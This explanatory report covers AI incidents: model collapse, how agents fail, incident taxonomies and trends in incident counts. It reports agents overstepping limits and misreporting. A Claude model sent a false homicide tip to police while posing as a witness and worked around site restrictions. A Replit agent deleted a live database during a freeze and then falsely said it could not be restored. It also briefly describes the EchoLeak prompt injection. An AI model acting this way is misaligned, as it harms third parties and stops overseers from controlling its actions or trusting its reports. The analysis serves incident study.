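This fix is easy and sensible, but it covers only questions about Grok itself. If Grok posts a false claim about somebody else and people repeat it, Grok can still find the claim in a later search and use it as a source.

### Training on machine-written text

Developers also train new models on text from the web, and a growing amount of it comes from older models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on ordinary text, then trained several more generations, each on the previous model's output. The text became repetitive and eventually nonsensical, which researchers call model collapse.

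When each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare material disappears first. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 sentences that a model writes, and the next model learns only from 1,000 of those sentences. The chance that the phrase is missing from all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Each generation can lose other rare phrases in the same way, and the losses are permanent because later models have no other source to learn them from.

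When models are trained on the output of earlier models, keeping human-written text in the training data limits the damage. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original data in each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding each generation's output to the existing data, instead of replacing that data, avoided collapse in the models they tested. Adding data is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly stay up.

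Researchers disagreed in 2025 about how reassuring this is. *Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob and colleagues, shows mathematically that in a simplified setting, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of collapse in the research and argued that several of the most alarming scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions, such as discarding all earlier data.

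The second view better fits the record of deployed models so far. They have kept improving as machine-written text has spread across the web, and it is hard to identify a harmful failure caused by training on such text. Developers filter their training data but rarely publish how, so it is unclear whether the filters are preventing damage or there is little to prevent. Grok's borrowed surname, by contrast, reached real users in about a week, without any retraining.

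## What changes when an AI agent can act on real systems?

The booksellers' programs could change prices and Wikipedia's bots could edit pages, but neither could do much else. An AI agent built on a large language model can do whatever its tools allow, which may include filling in web forms, running commands on a server or spending money. It also chooses its own steps, so its operator can't list in advance everything it might do.

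### How a mistake becomes an action

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop with three steps. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts by calling a tool, and observes the result, which it uses to plan again. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into real actions. If a chatbot writes a command that would delete a folder, the user can ignore it, but an agent's harness may run the same command immediately unless the operator has added an approval step.

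Reading the result of an action helps an agent when the result exposes a mistake. A programming error often shows up quickly in a failed test, which is one reason Reid and colleagues give for agents doing so well at software. Other mistakes stay hidden, and later steps build on them. If an agent picks the wrong customer's account when starting a refund, it can do the rest correctly and still pay the wrong person.

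Small error rates also add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself will finish a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Real agents catch some of their mistakes, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone by noticing the error afterward.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists "runaway retries", in which an agent repeats a failing action without limit. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a 2024 case in which an agent with access to a user's computer made unintended changes and left the machine unusable.

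An agent's action can also trigger another organisation's software. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a security test in which a model published a harmful software package to a public repository. The test was supposed to be a simulation, but the repository was real, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware.

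### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The submission implied that the sender might know something about one of the cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. Submitting a tip is the obvious example task for a page that collects tips.

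The false tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them about it on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent it, which includes the time Anthropic took both to find the tip and to report it. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the police said that technology companies must take steps to prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The model had posed as a person with knowledge of the killing, according to Rosenberg (2026) in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, so the police could hardly have traced the tip themselves.

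Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several kinds of behaviour, some of it on US federal, state and local government websites. Most of it was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. That label doesn't fit the false tip very well. Unless the model's instructions prohibited submitting forms, sending the tip was just a way of completing the task.

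Anthropic describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. The tip does seem to have had little effect, partly because it was labelled as spam, but a more convincing message could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The other cases are harder to judge because Anthropic withheld some details, including the organisations' names, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

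The website and the murder were real, though the tip might look like a test failure rather than a failure of a deployed system because Anthropic was using the model internally. The event would probably count as an incident under the AI Incident Database's rules, because something outside the AI system prevented the harm.

### A database deleted during a freeze

The best-known case of data loss in commercial use involves a coding agent from the company Replit. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application and had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Lemkin reported the loss in public posts, saying that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives.

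The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried a rollback and it worked. If he had believed the agent, its wrong answer could have done as much damage as the deletion. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this account of its own behavior is no better as evidence than Grok's explanations of its own posts.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agent Incident Registry* that Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, and that it ran several consequential commands without asking for approval of each one. Such an instruction makes a forbidden command less likely, but if the agent's login has permission to delete the database, the command will still work. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". Replit's chief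 executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Separating them is a better remedy than a more strongly worded instruction because it doesn't depend on the model obeying.

### Finding the cause

Knowing that an agent deleted a database does not explain why it happened. Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries to trace agent incidents to three kinds of cause.

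System factors are present wherever people use the agent, and include its training data, training methods, system prompt and the software around the model. Contextual factors are specific to one occasion. Examples are an ambiguous task, a tool with too many permissions or a webpage containing malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are the visible failures at the end of the chain. An agent may overlook an input, misinterpret it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe the agent's behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

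The table applies this framework to the false tip. The causes in the middle column are hypotheses based on public accounts.

| Kind of cause | What may have contributed | Records that would help to check |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training that rewarded finishing a task more than stopping to ask | Training documents, change logs, repeat runs of the same model version |
| Contextual factor | An open-ended task, randomly chosen live websites and a tool that could submit forms | The exact prompt, the page as the model received it, the tool's permissions |
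| Cognitive error | Overlooking that the site was real, or failing to treat a false tip as harmful | The model's written reasoning and a timed list of its actions |

The model's written reasoning might show which of the two possibilities in the last row occurred. If the model described the form as a practice exercise, it misunderstood its situation. If it mentioned a real investigation and submitted the form anyway, the failure was in its decision to submit. But Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its output, so investigators may also need to rerun the task with small changes. For example, they could add "do not submit anything" to the prompt and count how often the model still submits the form.

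The cause of the behaviour determines which remedy will work. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. That removes the contextual factor from the company's own tests, but customers' agents still need the web. If training contributed, those agents could behave the same way. Anthropic also said it was changing its training, so it seems to have taken both possibilities seriously.

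Outsiders rarely have enough information to do this analysis. Ezell and colleagues tried it on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let a malicious email extract confidential data. They could tell that the software's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for the user's or had told the two apart and complied anyway. Public incident databases usually lack this information too, because they rely mostly on news articles, which don't include activity logs.

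Even the developer may no longer have the logs. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI stored nothing by default. If a customer's agent had sent the Philadelphia tip under the 30-day rule, its log could have been deleted about seven weeks before the police heard of the tip.

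Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for an initial period and extending that period when someone needs to investigate or when an agent does riskier work, such as handling money. Longer storage increases the risk to users' privacy, because the logs contain their private messages and the pages they visited. Incident reports could include redacted logs, and investigators could request fuller versions.

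### What the Agent Incident Registry contains

Kumar and colleagues built a catalogue on agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The false tip isn't among them because Anthropic disclosed it a month later.

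Each record in the registry needs at least one source that the researchers could retrieve and a quotation that supports the claim. The registry covers generative AI systems and autonomous machines such as vehicles. It leaves out deepfakes, audits of biased outputs and conventional ranking tools, so it contains almost nothing on the kind of discrimination found at St George's.

The researchers labelled each record by the AI system's role. The agent acted in 380 records, was a target in 69, and produced output that a person acted on in 36. In two records, a researcher had only elicited a response. The researchers also recorded how the event became public and whether anyone suffered a real consequence. They count the Replit deletion as real harm, but not EchoLeak, because nobody has documented a customer who lost data through it.

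| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that researchers reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. This is not the rate at which agent failures hurt people, because security researchers publish many flaws that nobody has exploited, and each one lowers the percentage. Excluding the website that contributed the most records raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest contributors raises it to 40%.

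For the same reason, these records can't show that autonomy makes agents more dangerous, though it may well do so. Real harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants, which act with little independence, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 records about assistants are reported flaws or research demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. Among failures without an attacker, all four involving assistants caused harm, as did 13 of the 16 involving fully autonomous agents.

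The registry is more useful for checking what safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a database during a freeze, as happened in the Replit case, which involved no attacker. The Philadelphia case didn't involve one either. The count of 92 failures without an attacker somewhat overstates the gap, since many involve vehicles and other systems outside InjecAgent's scope. Only 38 involve generative agents that acted, but 34 of those caused real harm.

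The labels deserve some caution because one person assigned or settled them, and a second reviewer could see them while checking. The researchers therefore have no independent measure of agreement. They marked the AI system's role as debatable in 113 records. For 390 records, they couldn't tell from the sources whether a safeguard worked. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how serious the problem looks.

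### Many agents acting alike

Suppose 10,000 households use shopping agents to order from the same supplier, and each agent has a 2% chance of switching to a rival on any given day. If the agents decide independently, the rival gains about 200 customers a day, usually between 170 and 230, and can plan for them. If all the agents use the same model, instructions and data, they may all switch together. The average could still be 200 a day, but the rival would gain nobody on most days and all 10,000 customers on one day in fifty. It might then run out of stock or raise its prices, and the agents could all switch back.

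There seems to be no documented case of a large group of shopping agents acting the same way at once and causing a shortage or a price spike, so this risk is still a forecast. Reid and colleagues warn of failures at "population scale" where agents from many organisations meet on the open internet, but they are mainly concerned with where the technology is heading.

Some evidence supports the forecast. Pan and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so adding a second agent to check the first may provide less protection than it appears to. Two agents that each miss 5% of errors would together miss 0.25% if their misses were independent, but 5% if they always missed the same errors. Wang and Saxena's simulated market, in which copied decisions turned one fake headline into a crash, also supports the forecast. Outside experiments, the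 nearest precedent is the crash of May 2010, when many trading firms' much simpler programs paused at about the same time.

Shoppers can also switch suppliers together without agents, for example when a price-comparison site ranks a new supplier first. Switching together can be good, as it would be if the old supplier were selling contaminated food. Agents could make the switch faster and more uniform, but how much depends on how many people use the same model and how much their budgets and preferences differ, not only on the number of agents.

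In the example, if each agent waited a random time of up to a week before switching, the rival would gain about 1,400 customers a day instead of 10,000 at once. Getting every agent to wait is difficult. A company can add a delay to its own agents, and a marketplace can require one from every agent that trades there. But on the open internet, as Reid and colleagues point out, no central authority governs all the agents, so a supplier's only protection might be to limit how many orders it accepts.

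## How are failures classified?

To look for patterns across hundreds of incidents, researchers label each one using a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories. Some taxonomies classify failures by cause, and others by harm. The difference matters because similar harms can have different causes. For example, a harm taxonomy would group the St George's program with the American health-care tool because both disadvantaged people by race, even though the two failures had different causes and remedies.

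### Why a failure happened

*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) presents Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), a scheme designed for recording the causes of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). GMF records the system's purpose, the technology it used, and the technical faults that led to the harm. Annotators start with the purpose, because it is nearly always clear from news reports. They then infer the technology and faults from general technical knowledge and the labels of earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose.

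One of Pittaras and McGregor's examples is a Palestinian man whose Facebook post said "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software translated it as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The software's goal was clearly translation. Pittaras and McGregor identified its method from a news report that mentioned Facebook's switch to neural networks. No report explained the fault, so they relied on similar translation failures and the known difficulty of Arabic dialects to choose "limited training data" and "distributional bias", meaning roughly that the training examples didn't represent real use.

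Because so much of this is inference, annotators mark every GMF label "known" if it almost certainly applies or "potential" if it probably does, and attach the passage that supports it. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". This is an honest way to handle missing information, but annotators consult earlier labels, so a wrong guess about one translation system makes the same guess more likely for the next.

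The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes the first taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which used much broader causes. "Specification" means the system's behaviour didn't match what its designer or operator wanted. "Robustness" means a change in the system's surroundings or inputs made it unsafe, and "assurance" means people couldn't adequately monitor or control it. CSET's annotators could choose more than one cause. They chose specification for 45 of about 100 incidents and couldn't determine any cause for 22.

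The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks that researchers have described, records whether a human or an AI system was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows these labels for 988 incidents. The timing field is of little use there because 958 of them are labeled "post-deployment", as expected in a database about systems in use.

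### What harm it did

CSET's later report *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) distinguishes tangible harm, which other people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they generally can't observe directly. Tangible harms include a broken arm, lost income and a damaged car, while intangible harms include discrimination, hate speech and loss of privacy. An incident can involve both. For example, the Dutch tax authority used a risk prediction system and wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The families' debts were a tangible harm, and treating a second nationality as a sign of fraud was an intangible one.

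The framework also separates harm that happened from harm that could have happened. If a self-driving car runs a red light and injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, because the same fault could hurt someone later. In CSETv1, its second taxonomy for the AIID, CSET makes these distinctions only for tangible harm, because news reports rarely contain enough detail to make them for intangible harm.

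CSETv1 tracks three intangible harms in particular: harmful content, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Annotators need only be able to describe the group affected by these harms, whereas the victim of a tangible harm must be potentially identifiable. This helps annotators classify biased rankings, since rejected applicants may never learn what happened to them.

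CSETv1 defines AI narrowly, leaving out rule-based programs and traditional statistics. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a formula for kidney function that included a multiplier for race. CSETv1 doesn't count this as an AI harm, although hospitals used the formula for decades and it probably affected the care of tens of thousands of Black Americans.

MIT's domain taxonomy sorts incidents into seven subject areas, which the AIID's version divides into 23 subdomains:

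- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

This taxonomy mixes harms with causes, though Sidhu and colleagues class it as a harm taxonomy. Its labels include "unfair discrimination", which is a harm to people, and "lack of capability or robustness", which is a fault in a system. The second label applies to 253 of the 988 incidents, about a quarter, and to nearly all of those in its domain. It is so broad that a reader can learn little from it about what went wrong.

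### Six ways that AI leads to harm

Harm can come from misuse as well as from faulty systems, as the misuse of Grok's image tools showed. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses cases from the AIID to identify six mechanisms. The examples below illustrate these mechanisms but are not Hoffmann's own.

- **Harm by design:** someone builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that undresses people in photographs.
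- **Misuse:** someone uses a system to cause harm against its developer's intentions, such as a fraudster with a voice-cloning tool.
- **Attacks on AI systems:** someone makes a system misbehave, perhaps by hiding instructions in an email.
- **AI failures:** the system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased.
- **Failures of human oversight:** a person who should catch the system's mistakes doesn't.
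- **Integration harm:** the system works as intended, but using it in a particular setting has harmful side effects.

The last two are easy to overlook in a scheme such as GMF, which covers only technical faults. CSET argues that rules aimed at AI models alone could neglect them too. It adds that a model's capabilities have so far been a weak guide to the risk of harm, since many incidents involve systems built for a single task. This is a useful warning against regulating only the most powerful models, but reported incidents can't show how risky each kind of system is without data on how widely people use it.

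### Three failures, coded under each scheme

The table below classifies three failures: the St George's program, Grok's posts of July 2025 and the Wikipedia bots that undid each other's edits. Labels published in the AIID are in plain text, and interpretations made for this comparison are in italics. All the GMF entries are in italics because the AIID lists GMF as applied to St George's and the bots but doesn't display the labels on their pages.

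| Scheme | St George's | Grok, July 2025 | Wikipedia bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF: goal | *Known: ranking applicants* | *Known: chatbot* | *Known: automated content curation* |
| GMF: method | *Potential: regression* | *Known: transformer* | *Potential: conditional logic* |
| GMF: failure cause | *Known: distributional bias* | *Potential: outdated instructions, distributional bias* | *Nothing that fits a single bot* |
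| CSETv0: cause | Specification | *Specification* | Specification, robustness, assurance |
| CSETv1: tangible harm | *Unclear: lost careers and income* | *None established* | Nobody harmed |
| CSETv1: intangible harm of special interest | Yes | *Yes: hate speech* | No |
| MIT: causal labels | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | AI, unintentional, post-deployment |
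| MIT: subdomain | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Exposure to toxic content | Lack of capability or robustness |
| Six mechanisms | *AI failure* | *AI failure, plus some misuse* | *Integration harm, if any* |

MIT's causal labels are the same for all three failures, which otherwise have almost nothing in common. Software assigned the labels, and a human annotator might well disagree with some of them. MIT counts choosing poor training data as a human cause, which fits the St George's case. It also counts deliberately programming a system to show bias as intentional, and the St George's program contained explicit penalties.

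GMF distinguishes the three cases best, but only where somebody knows the cause. For Grok, "potential" is the strongest label the evidence supports, because nobody outside xAI could check its account of the old instructions. The CSETv1 "yes" for St George's doesn't establish that AI was involved. According to the AI Incident Database, annotators answer that question without considering whether it was, and a scoring program from 1979 might not meet CSET's definition of AI.

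The Wikipedia bots are the hardest to classify. CSET's annotators selected all three causes in the first taxonomy, which does little to narrow down what went wrong. For the second taxonomy, they noted that the bots were unlikely to use machine learning and that "Nobody experienced any harm". Yet the same page of the AI Incident Database, *Incident 7*, lists the Wikimedia Foundation and Wikipedia's editors and users as harmed. It also lists Wikipedia as the bots' developer, although volunteers wrote and ran them.

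MIT's label implies that the bots weren't capable enough for their tasks. Some did have bugs, but a feedback loop can form without a faulty component, as it did with the two booksellers' pricing rules. None of these schemes has a field for properties of a pair of systems, such as loop gain.

Of these taxonomies, CSETv1 comes closest to capturing feedback loops, because it records whether several AI systems interacted. But it excludes rule-based programs, so the booksellers' software and most of the Wikipedia bots probably wouldn't count. MIT has since added a 24th subdomain for risks from interacting AI systems, which would suit loops better than the label the AIID displays. To explain a loop, a record would also need to show what each system passed to the next, how strongly the next one reacted and how long each round took.

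### One incident or many?

Editors must decide which reports belong to an incident before anyone can label it. The AI Incident Database groups 34 reports about Grok's antisemitic posts into one incident, *Incident 1146*. Grok's remarks about "white genocide" two months earlier have their own entry, with 22 reports. Separating them makes sense because the content and apparent cause differed.

Editors match reports to incidents by hand. Russo and colleagues trained a language-processing model to help by comparing the text of a new report with the incidents on file. The correct incident was among its top three suggestions for 98% of test reports, compared with 77% when it used only titles. This would save editors time, but every test report belonged to an incident already on file, so the test doesn't show whether the model can recognise a report of a new incident.

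Repeated failures are harder to organise because outsiders often can't tell whether two failures had the same cause. The AIID defines a "variant" as a repeat of a known failure by the same system for the same reasons. It lists each variant under the first incident and doesn't require an outside news report for it. This is practical for a chatbot with millions of users, since journalists will never cover most of its errors.

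A single incident in the AI Incident Database can represent one harmless mistake or many deaths. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, written by people who maintain the database and its taxonomies, gives examples involving Tesla's driver-assistance software. Some cases have separate entries because their details are distinctive, such as a car that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Other reports combine many crashes without enough technical detail to separate them. One entry covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

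The editors use the Dutch benefits scandal as their main example of a practice that is hard to treat as an event. It is unclear when the discriminatory parts of the algorithm came into use. The end of the harm is just as hard to date, because many children went into foster care and families struggled with the debts. Editors could record the scandal as one incident, which would make it look no bigger than a single crash, or as one incident per family, which would add thousands of entries and swamp the rest of the database.

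The AIID's dates for long-running failures can be inconsistent. The St George's record has a mistaken incident date of March 1998, a CSETv1 year of 1979 and a description that covers 1982 to 1986. The record for the Wikipedia bots has an incident date of February 2017, when newspapers reported the study, and a CSETv1 year of 2001, when the study's data began. Neither is the date on which two particular bots started to undo each other's edits. CSET's first taxonomy had separate fields for the beginning and end of an incident, which suits long-running practices better.

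Causes are also harder to find when an incident lasts a long time, because developers may replace the model or add safeguards in the meantime. Some harms have no clear individual victims. For example, the AIID includes a report that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The editors chose to include such cases but describe them as perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

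### How far do coders agree?

If two people label the same incident differently, a count based on either person's labels is uncertain. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters a great deal when one label is much more common than the others. In MIT's timing field, 97% of incidents are post-deployment, so two coders who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 94% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.

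CSET has two people code each incident independently and then reviews the results. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators agreed most readily about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call the effect on fans disappointment, and others emotional distress. Clearer definitions and examples reduced such disagreements but didn't eliminate them. Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement as information, because it may mean that the system or its failure is hard to understand. It may also mean that a category is badly defined.

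Mengesha and colleagues measured agreement on a narrower task, deciding whether an incident matched a particular monitoring question. Average kappa between people was 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other, at 0.69 and 0.81. These averages come from at most six pairs of raters per topic, and the researchers suspect that one person may have seen the model's labels. They call the result a sanity check.

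In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to incidents, two annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76, and a language model agreed with them at 0.84 and 0.88. Agreement varied widely by category, however. The two annotators' kappa was only 0.17 for measures against conflicts of interest, so there is little reason to trust counts of that kind of response.

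Coders can agree and still be wrong, particularly when they all read the same news stories. An older copy of the Wikipedia record in the AI Incident Database describes the bots as vandalism removers and gives Xqbot and DarknessBot as a leading example. Geiger and Halfaker found that those two bots actually repaired redirects, but any number of careful coders could have repeated the mistake.

### Labels written by language models

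Annotators have labelled only a minority of the incidents in the AIID. In September 2024, it held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSETv1 labels and 188 had GMF labels, or roughly a quarter each. One reason is the time labelling takes. Pittaras and McGregor estimated three to five minutes per incident when suitable GMF labels already existed, but 20 to 30 minutes when annotators had to create new ones.

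The MIT labels cover far more incidents because a language model assigns them. Grok's July 2025 record, for example, has only MIT labels. Sidhu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no taxonomy had been applied to the whole AIID, although the MIT AI Risk Repository says its own tracker covers the full dataset. According to the repository, the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The repository also warns that some labels are wrong and that users should treat trends as indicative.

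Labels can change when the classification software is updated. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 35% of incidents in the EU AI Act's high-risk category, but the newer version puts 26% there. For new incidents alone to explain the drop, the database would have had to grow by about a third with no high-risk additions. The pipeline much more likely reclassified old incidents. Figures from different years may therefore not be comparable unless the same version of the software produced them.

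Researchers try to make automated labels more reliable by repeating the classification. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), a language model classified each AIID incident three times, and the researchers kept the categories that appeared at least twice. If the model made a particular mistake in 10% of attempts, independently each time, this method would reduce the error rate to about 3%. It wouldn't help if the model consistently misunderstood a category, because the model would make the same mistake each time.

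Using different models helps with that problem, but it doesn't correct a taxonomy that doesn't fit the data. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), three models voted on how to classify 6,639 incidents, using 20 categories designed for language model security. A biased hiring tool fits none of these categories, so its correct label is "out of scope". The results would therefore contain no information about unfair rankings even if the models agreed perfectly.

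### Several taxonomies or one standard?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts several taxonomies because it assumes that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. According to its *List of taxonomies*, each must meet a standard of quality and completeness, but its contributors remain responsible for it. Sidhu and colleagues defend this variety. A cause taxonomy and a harm taxonomy can describe the same incident without conflict, whereas conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because they determine what companies must report. Users' needs also differ, since an engineer might search for systems with similar faults while a regulator might look for the groups most often harmed.

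A single standard could also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of methods written before the transformer, the design behind most current language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Adding categories over time would make old and new counts harder to compare.

Separate taxonomies make it hard to combine evidence. Hoffmann and Frase note that the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository both showed steep growth but very different totals, probably because they define and collect harms differently. They propose a shared core that organisations can adapt, as long as they document every change. This has begun on a small scale. The MIT AI Risk Repository now also rates incidents on ten types of harm based on CSET's work.

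A common standard would probably work best if it covered the facts that every taxonomy needs: which systems were involved, who was affected, when the harm began and ended, and what evidence supports each claim. In cybersecurity, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme already gives each publicly known software flaw one identifier, so that companies, researchers and governments can be sure they mean the same flaw. A similar identifier for each AI incident would let researchers find the same case in several databases and compare how each had labelled it.

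## Are failures becoming more common?

Reported AI incidents have more than doubled in two years. People also use AI systems far more now, and journalists cover them more, so the increase doesn't show that the systems fail more often. In the few cases where researchers could account for growing use, total harm seems to have risen while harm per use fell.

### The counts

The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures that *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) compiles. The annual count grew by just over 55% in both 2024 and 2025. The incidents are alleged harms and near harms that people submitted and editors accepted.

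The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to collect press reports in many languages, so its numbers are much larger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 over six months, a rate of about 3,900 a year. Those figures exclude hazards. With hazards included, the monitor had about 19,660 entries in early December 2026.

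Neither organisation's totals are final. TechRound, a technology news site, reported only 346 AIID incidents for 2025, probably because it counted earlier. Reports can arrive long after an event, so the latest year's total will often be too low at first. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average delay of 170 days for driverless cars.

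The number of records added in a given period is an even poorer guide to whether failures are becoming more common. The AIID gained 108 records from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July 2026. But *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that the later batch partly reflects what its editor chose to research. After seeing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton worked backwards through the local press, and at least 15 of the 148 records concern Kosovo. The batch also includes a much older failure, of earthquake warnings in February 2023.

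A small group of people also submits most of the AIID's material. By the time Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so one active volunteer could noticeably change the count for a country or topic.

The OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a week later can be counted as a second incident. The monitor also listed the same fall in Bitcoin's price twice on a single day, 4 December 2026. It classed both entries as hazards because investors feared that AI might one day break the encryption that protects the currency.

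### More fraud and more fakes

Most of the growth involves deliberate misuse. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that AIID incidents involving malicious actors have increased eightfold since 2022, more than any other category. Before 2023, driverless cars, face recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often involved. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video, which shows real people doing or saying things they never did, have outnumbered all three combined.

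The MIT AI Risk Repository publishes incident labels assigned by a language model. According to those labels, fraud and targeted manipulation made up a larger share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. A separate classification of the AIID's 2025 records, described by TechRound, found deepfakes in 179 of 346. The two results agree well, but they use the same records, so they share any bias in what people submitted.

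The share of incidents that the model attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period. A category's share also falls when other categories grow faster, so this decline doesn't show that systems became more reliable.

Biased rankings make up a small part of the record. Booth reports that discrimination incidents fell in 2025. Atherton placed only five of the 148 records in the AIID's summer 2026 batch under employment, pricing and profiling. The five include the dispute over Meta's layoffs and an allegation that Eightfold's hiring tools secretly scored applicants.

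Offensive output is harder to track because it is spread across several categories. The same batch contains 12 records of sexual images and 11 of chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or similar risks, but no separate group for hateful posts. The number of records is also a poor measure of scale, since the OECD has a single entry for the estimated 3 million sexualised images that Grok made.

Automated feedback loops have no group of their own either, so nobody can tell from these categories whether they are becoming more common. The closest group, with 11 records, covers AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In one case, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's director of AI alignment despite commands to stop.

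### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

N = E × h × r

Here E is exposure, the amount of use in which a system could cause harm. h is the number of harmful events per use, and r is the share of those events that reach the database. A rise in N can come from any of the three.

Suppose a database lists 200 incidents in a year when people use a system 10 million times, and 300 the next year, when they use it 20 million times. Listed incidents have risen by half, but the rate has fallen by a quarter, from 20 to 15 per million uses. If the same share of incidents was reported in both years, the system has become safer to use, although more people have been harmed.

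That "if" matters a great deal. The table keeps the same two counts and changes only the share of incidents that reach the database.

| Share reported, first year and second year | Actual incidents | Actual incidents per million uses | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, then 10% | 2,000, then 3,000 | 200, then 150 | Down 25% |
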